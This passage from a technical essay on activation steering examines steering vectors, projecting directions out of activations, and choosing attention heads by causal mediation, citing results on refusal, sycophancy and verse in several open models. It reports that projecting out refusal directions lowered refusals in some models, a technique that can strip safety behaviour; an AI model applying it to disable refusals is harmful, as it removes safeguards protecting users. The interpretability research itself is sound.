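The practical conclusion still looks right, because other experiments support it better. Braun and colleagues' vectors for the same behaviour worked about equally well even when they were almost at right angles to each other. In the state-tracking task, at most 13% of a function vector's squared length lay in the dimensions changed by the direct edit, yet the vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, not far below the direct edit's 80%. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded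 Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for different traits, such as autonomy and risk calibration, changed overlapping behaviours even though no two had a cosine above 0.086.

Researchers should be careful about calling part of a successful vector the place where a behaviour is located. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, trained steering vectors that use only 10% to 30% of the dimensions and keep 97% to 100% of the effect of full vectors on three behaviours. This result is useful for steering, but they also describe these dimensions as the ones that carry the behaviour, which assumes that training found the dimensions the model itself uses. The same caution applies to the small part of a vector that kept 96.3% of its effect on answer letters.

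### Removing a direction

Removal can separate vectors that steering can't. To project a direction out, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

Suppose the activation is $(1, 0)$ and later layers again use only the first coordinate. Projecting out $(1, 0)$ reduces that coordinate to 0, but projecting out $(1, 5)$, which steers just as well, only reduces it to 0.96.

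Experiments from 2026 found this pattern in probes for refusal and sycophancy, across four model families. The directions came either from a difference of means or from logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe. All of them could steer, and nearly all detected the behaviour with an AUC of at least 0.91. (The difference of means for refusal in Mistral was an exception, at 0.49.) Projecting them out gave much less consistent results:

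| | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama 3 | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Refusal, Gemma 2 | Behaviour rose by 3 points | Behaviour fell |
| Sycophancy, Llama 3 | Behaviour fell | No effect |
| Refusal, Mistral 7B | No reduction | No reduction at 3 of 4 training checkpoints |

Neither way of finding the direction is always better. A difference of means includes anything that differs between the two groups of examples. If refused requests also tend to be more formal, the vector has a formality component, and if that component is large, the vector resembles $(1, 5)$. In Gemma, the experimenter first removed the direction along which examples within the same group varied most, then computed the difference of means again. Projecting out the new direction cut refusals by 17 points.

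A model may still use a direction even if projecting it out doesn't reduce the behaviour, because other components may supply the same information. A reduction is conclusive only if projecting out random directions has a smaller effect. It would therefore be a mistake to treat removal as the only test of causation. Both components in Khemais's example would fail that test, although both control the answer.

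### Choosing attention heads by intervening on them

Copying can also be used to decide where to steer. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, start with pairs of prompts such as "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?", and record the model's answer to each. They then run the prose prompt again with the output of one attention head copied from the verse run. The head's score is

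$$\text{IE} = \log \pi(r_{\text{verse}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}) - \log \pi(r_{\text{prose}} \mid p_{\text{prose}},\, z \leftarrow z_{\text{verse}})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of a complete answer, $p$ the prompt, $r$ the recorded answer and $z$ the head's output. Suppose the log-probabilities are −60 for the verse answer and −20 for the prose answer without copying, a difference of −40. If copying one head changes them to −45 and −25, its score is −20, so the head has moved the model 20 units towards verse. The researchers rank all the heads by their average scores and steer the top few per cent.

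This should avoid the inverted heads that Torop and colleagues found, because a head that works against the behaviour gets a low score even if it detects the behaviour well. Testing each head separately takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also tried a gradient-based estimate that scores all the heads for a pair of prompts in two forward passes and one backward pass.

They compared these methods with selection by probes, on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if a judge gave it full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. The table shows average success rates over many strengths and numbers of heads:

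| How the heads were chosen | Three steering methods | Difference-of-means steering only |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Gradient estimate of copying | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Probes | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| At random | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Setting heads to zero | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Selection by copying was better on average than selection by probes, especially with difference-of-means vectors. But probes beat both copying methods in 5 of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method. For example, probes scored 0.45 and copying 0.20 for verse in Qwen when the steering method replaced a head's output with an average.

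The researchers set heads to zero on the prose prompt and looked for a shift towards verse, which finds heads that suppress verse. A test of necessity would zero heads on the verse prompt and look for a loss of verse, so the poor overall result for zeroing doesn't mean that necessity is a bad guide.

The comparison and the selection of heads used the same 50 prompts per task. On other datasets, steering the heads selected by copying succeeded in 10% to 30% of cases for sycophancy, 40% to 80% for refusal and 20% to 80% for verse. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also report that steering every head at once worked equally well for some models and tasks, and that steering a random 3% of heads always succeeded in reducing sycophancy on the original prompts. Copying therefore finds heads that can control a behaviour, but often many other heads can control it too.

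### Does control need a mechanism?

Someone who only wants to change a model's output could reply that most of this is irrelevant. If a vector reliably makes a model write in Chinese, it doesn't matter whether the model would ever produce that activation unaided or whether a different vector would work as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept using steering vectors this way but object to reading meaning into them.

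The reply is right about control under tested conditions, where a reliable effect from a large push is enough. But even this modest standard requires an intervention, so accurate prediction alone doesn't establish causation. An observer who predicts with more than 90% accuracy hasn't met the standard, because they haven't intervened.

Joshi and colleagues answer that an effect may not hold under new conditions if its mechanism is unknown. They point to edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and to steering vectors that go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Someone who knew the mechanism could tell in advance which changes matter. In the model with $r$ and $c$, someone who knows only that $(1, 1)$ steers has no basis for predicting that it will still work after an adapter overwrites $r$, but someone who also knows that refusal depends on $c$ can predict this.

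This is a good argument, but there is little evidence yet that components chosen by causal tests generalise better in practice. The heads selected by copying often failed on new datasets. When the new conditions are available, retesting the vector will often be easier than finding out why it works.

Researchers cannot retest under conditions they cannot create beforehand, such as attacks that nobody has thought of. Reliable steering also does not help much for removing a behaviour by projecting out a direction, as with the logistic-regression direction for sycophancy in Llama 3.
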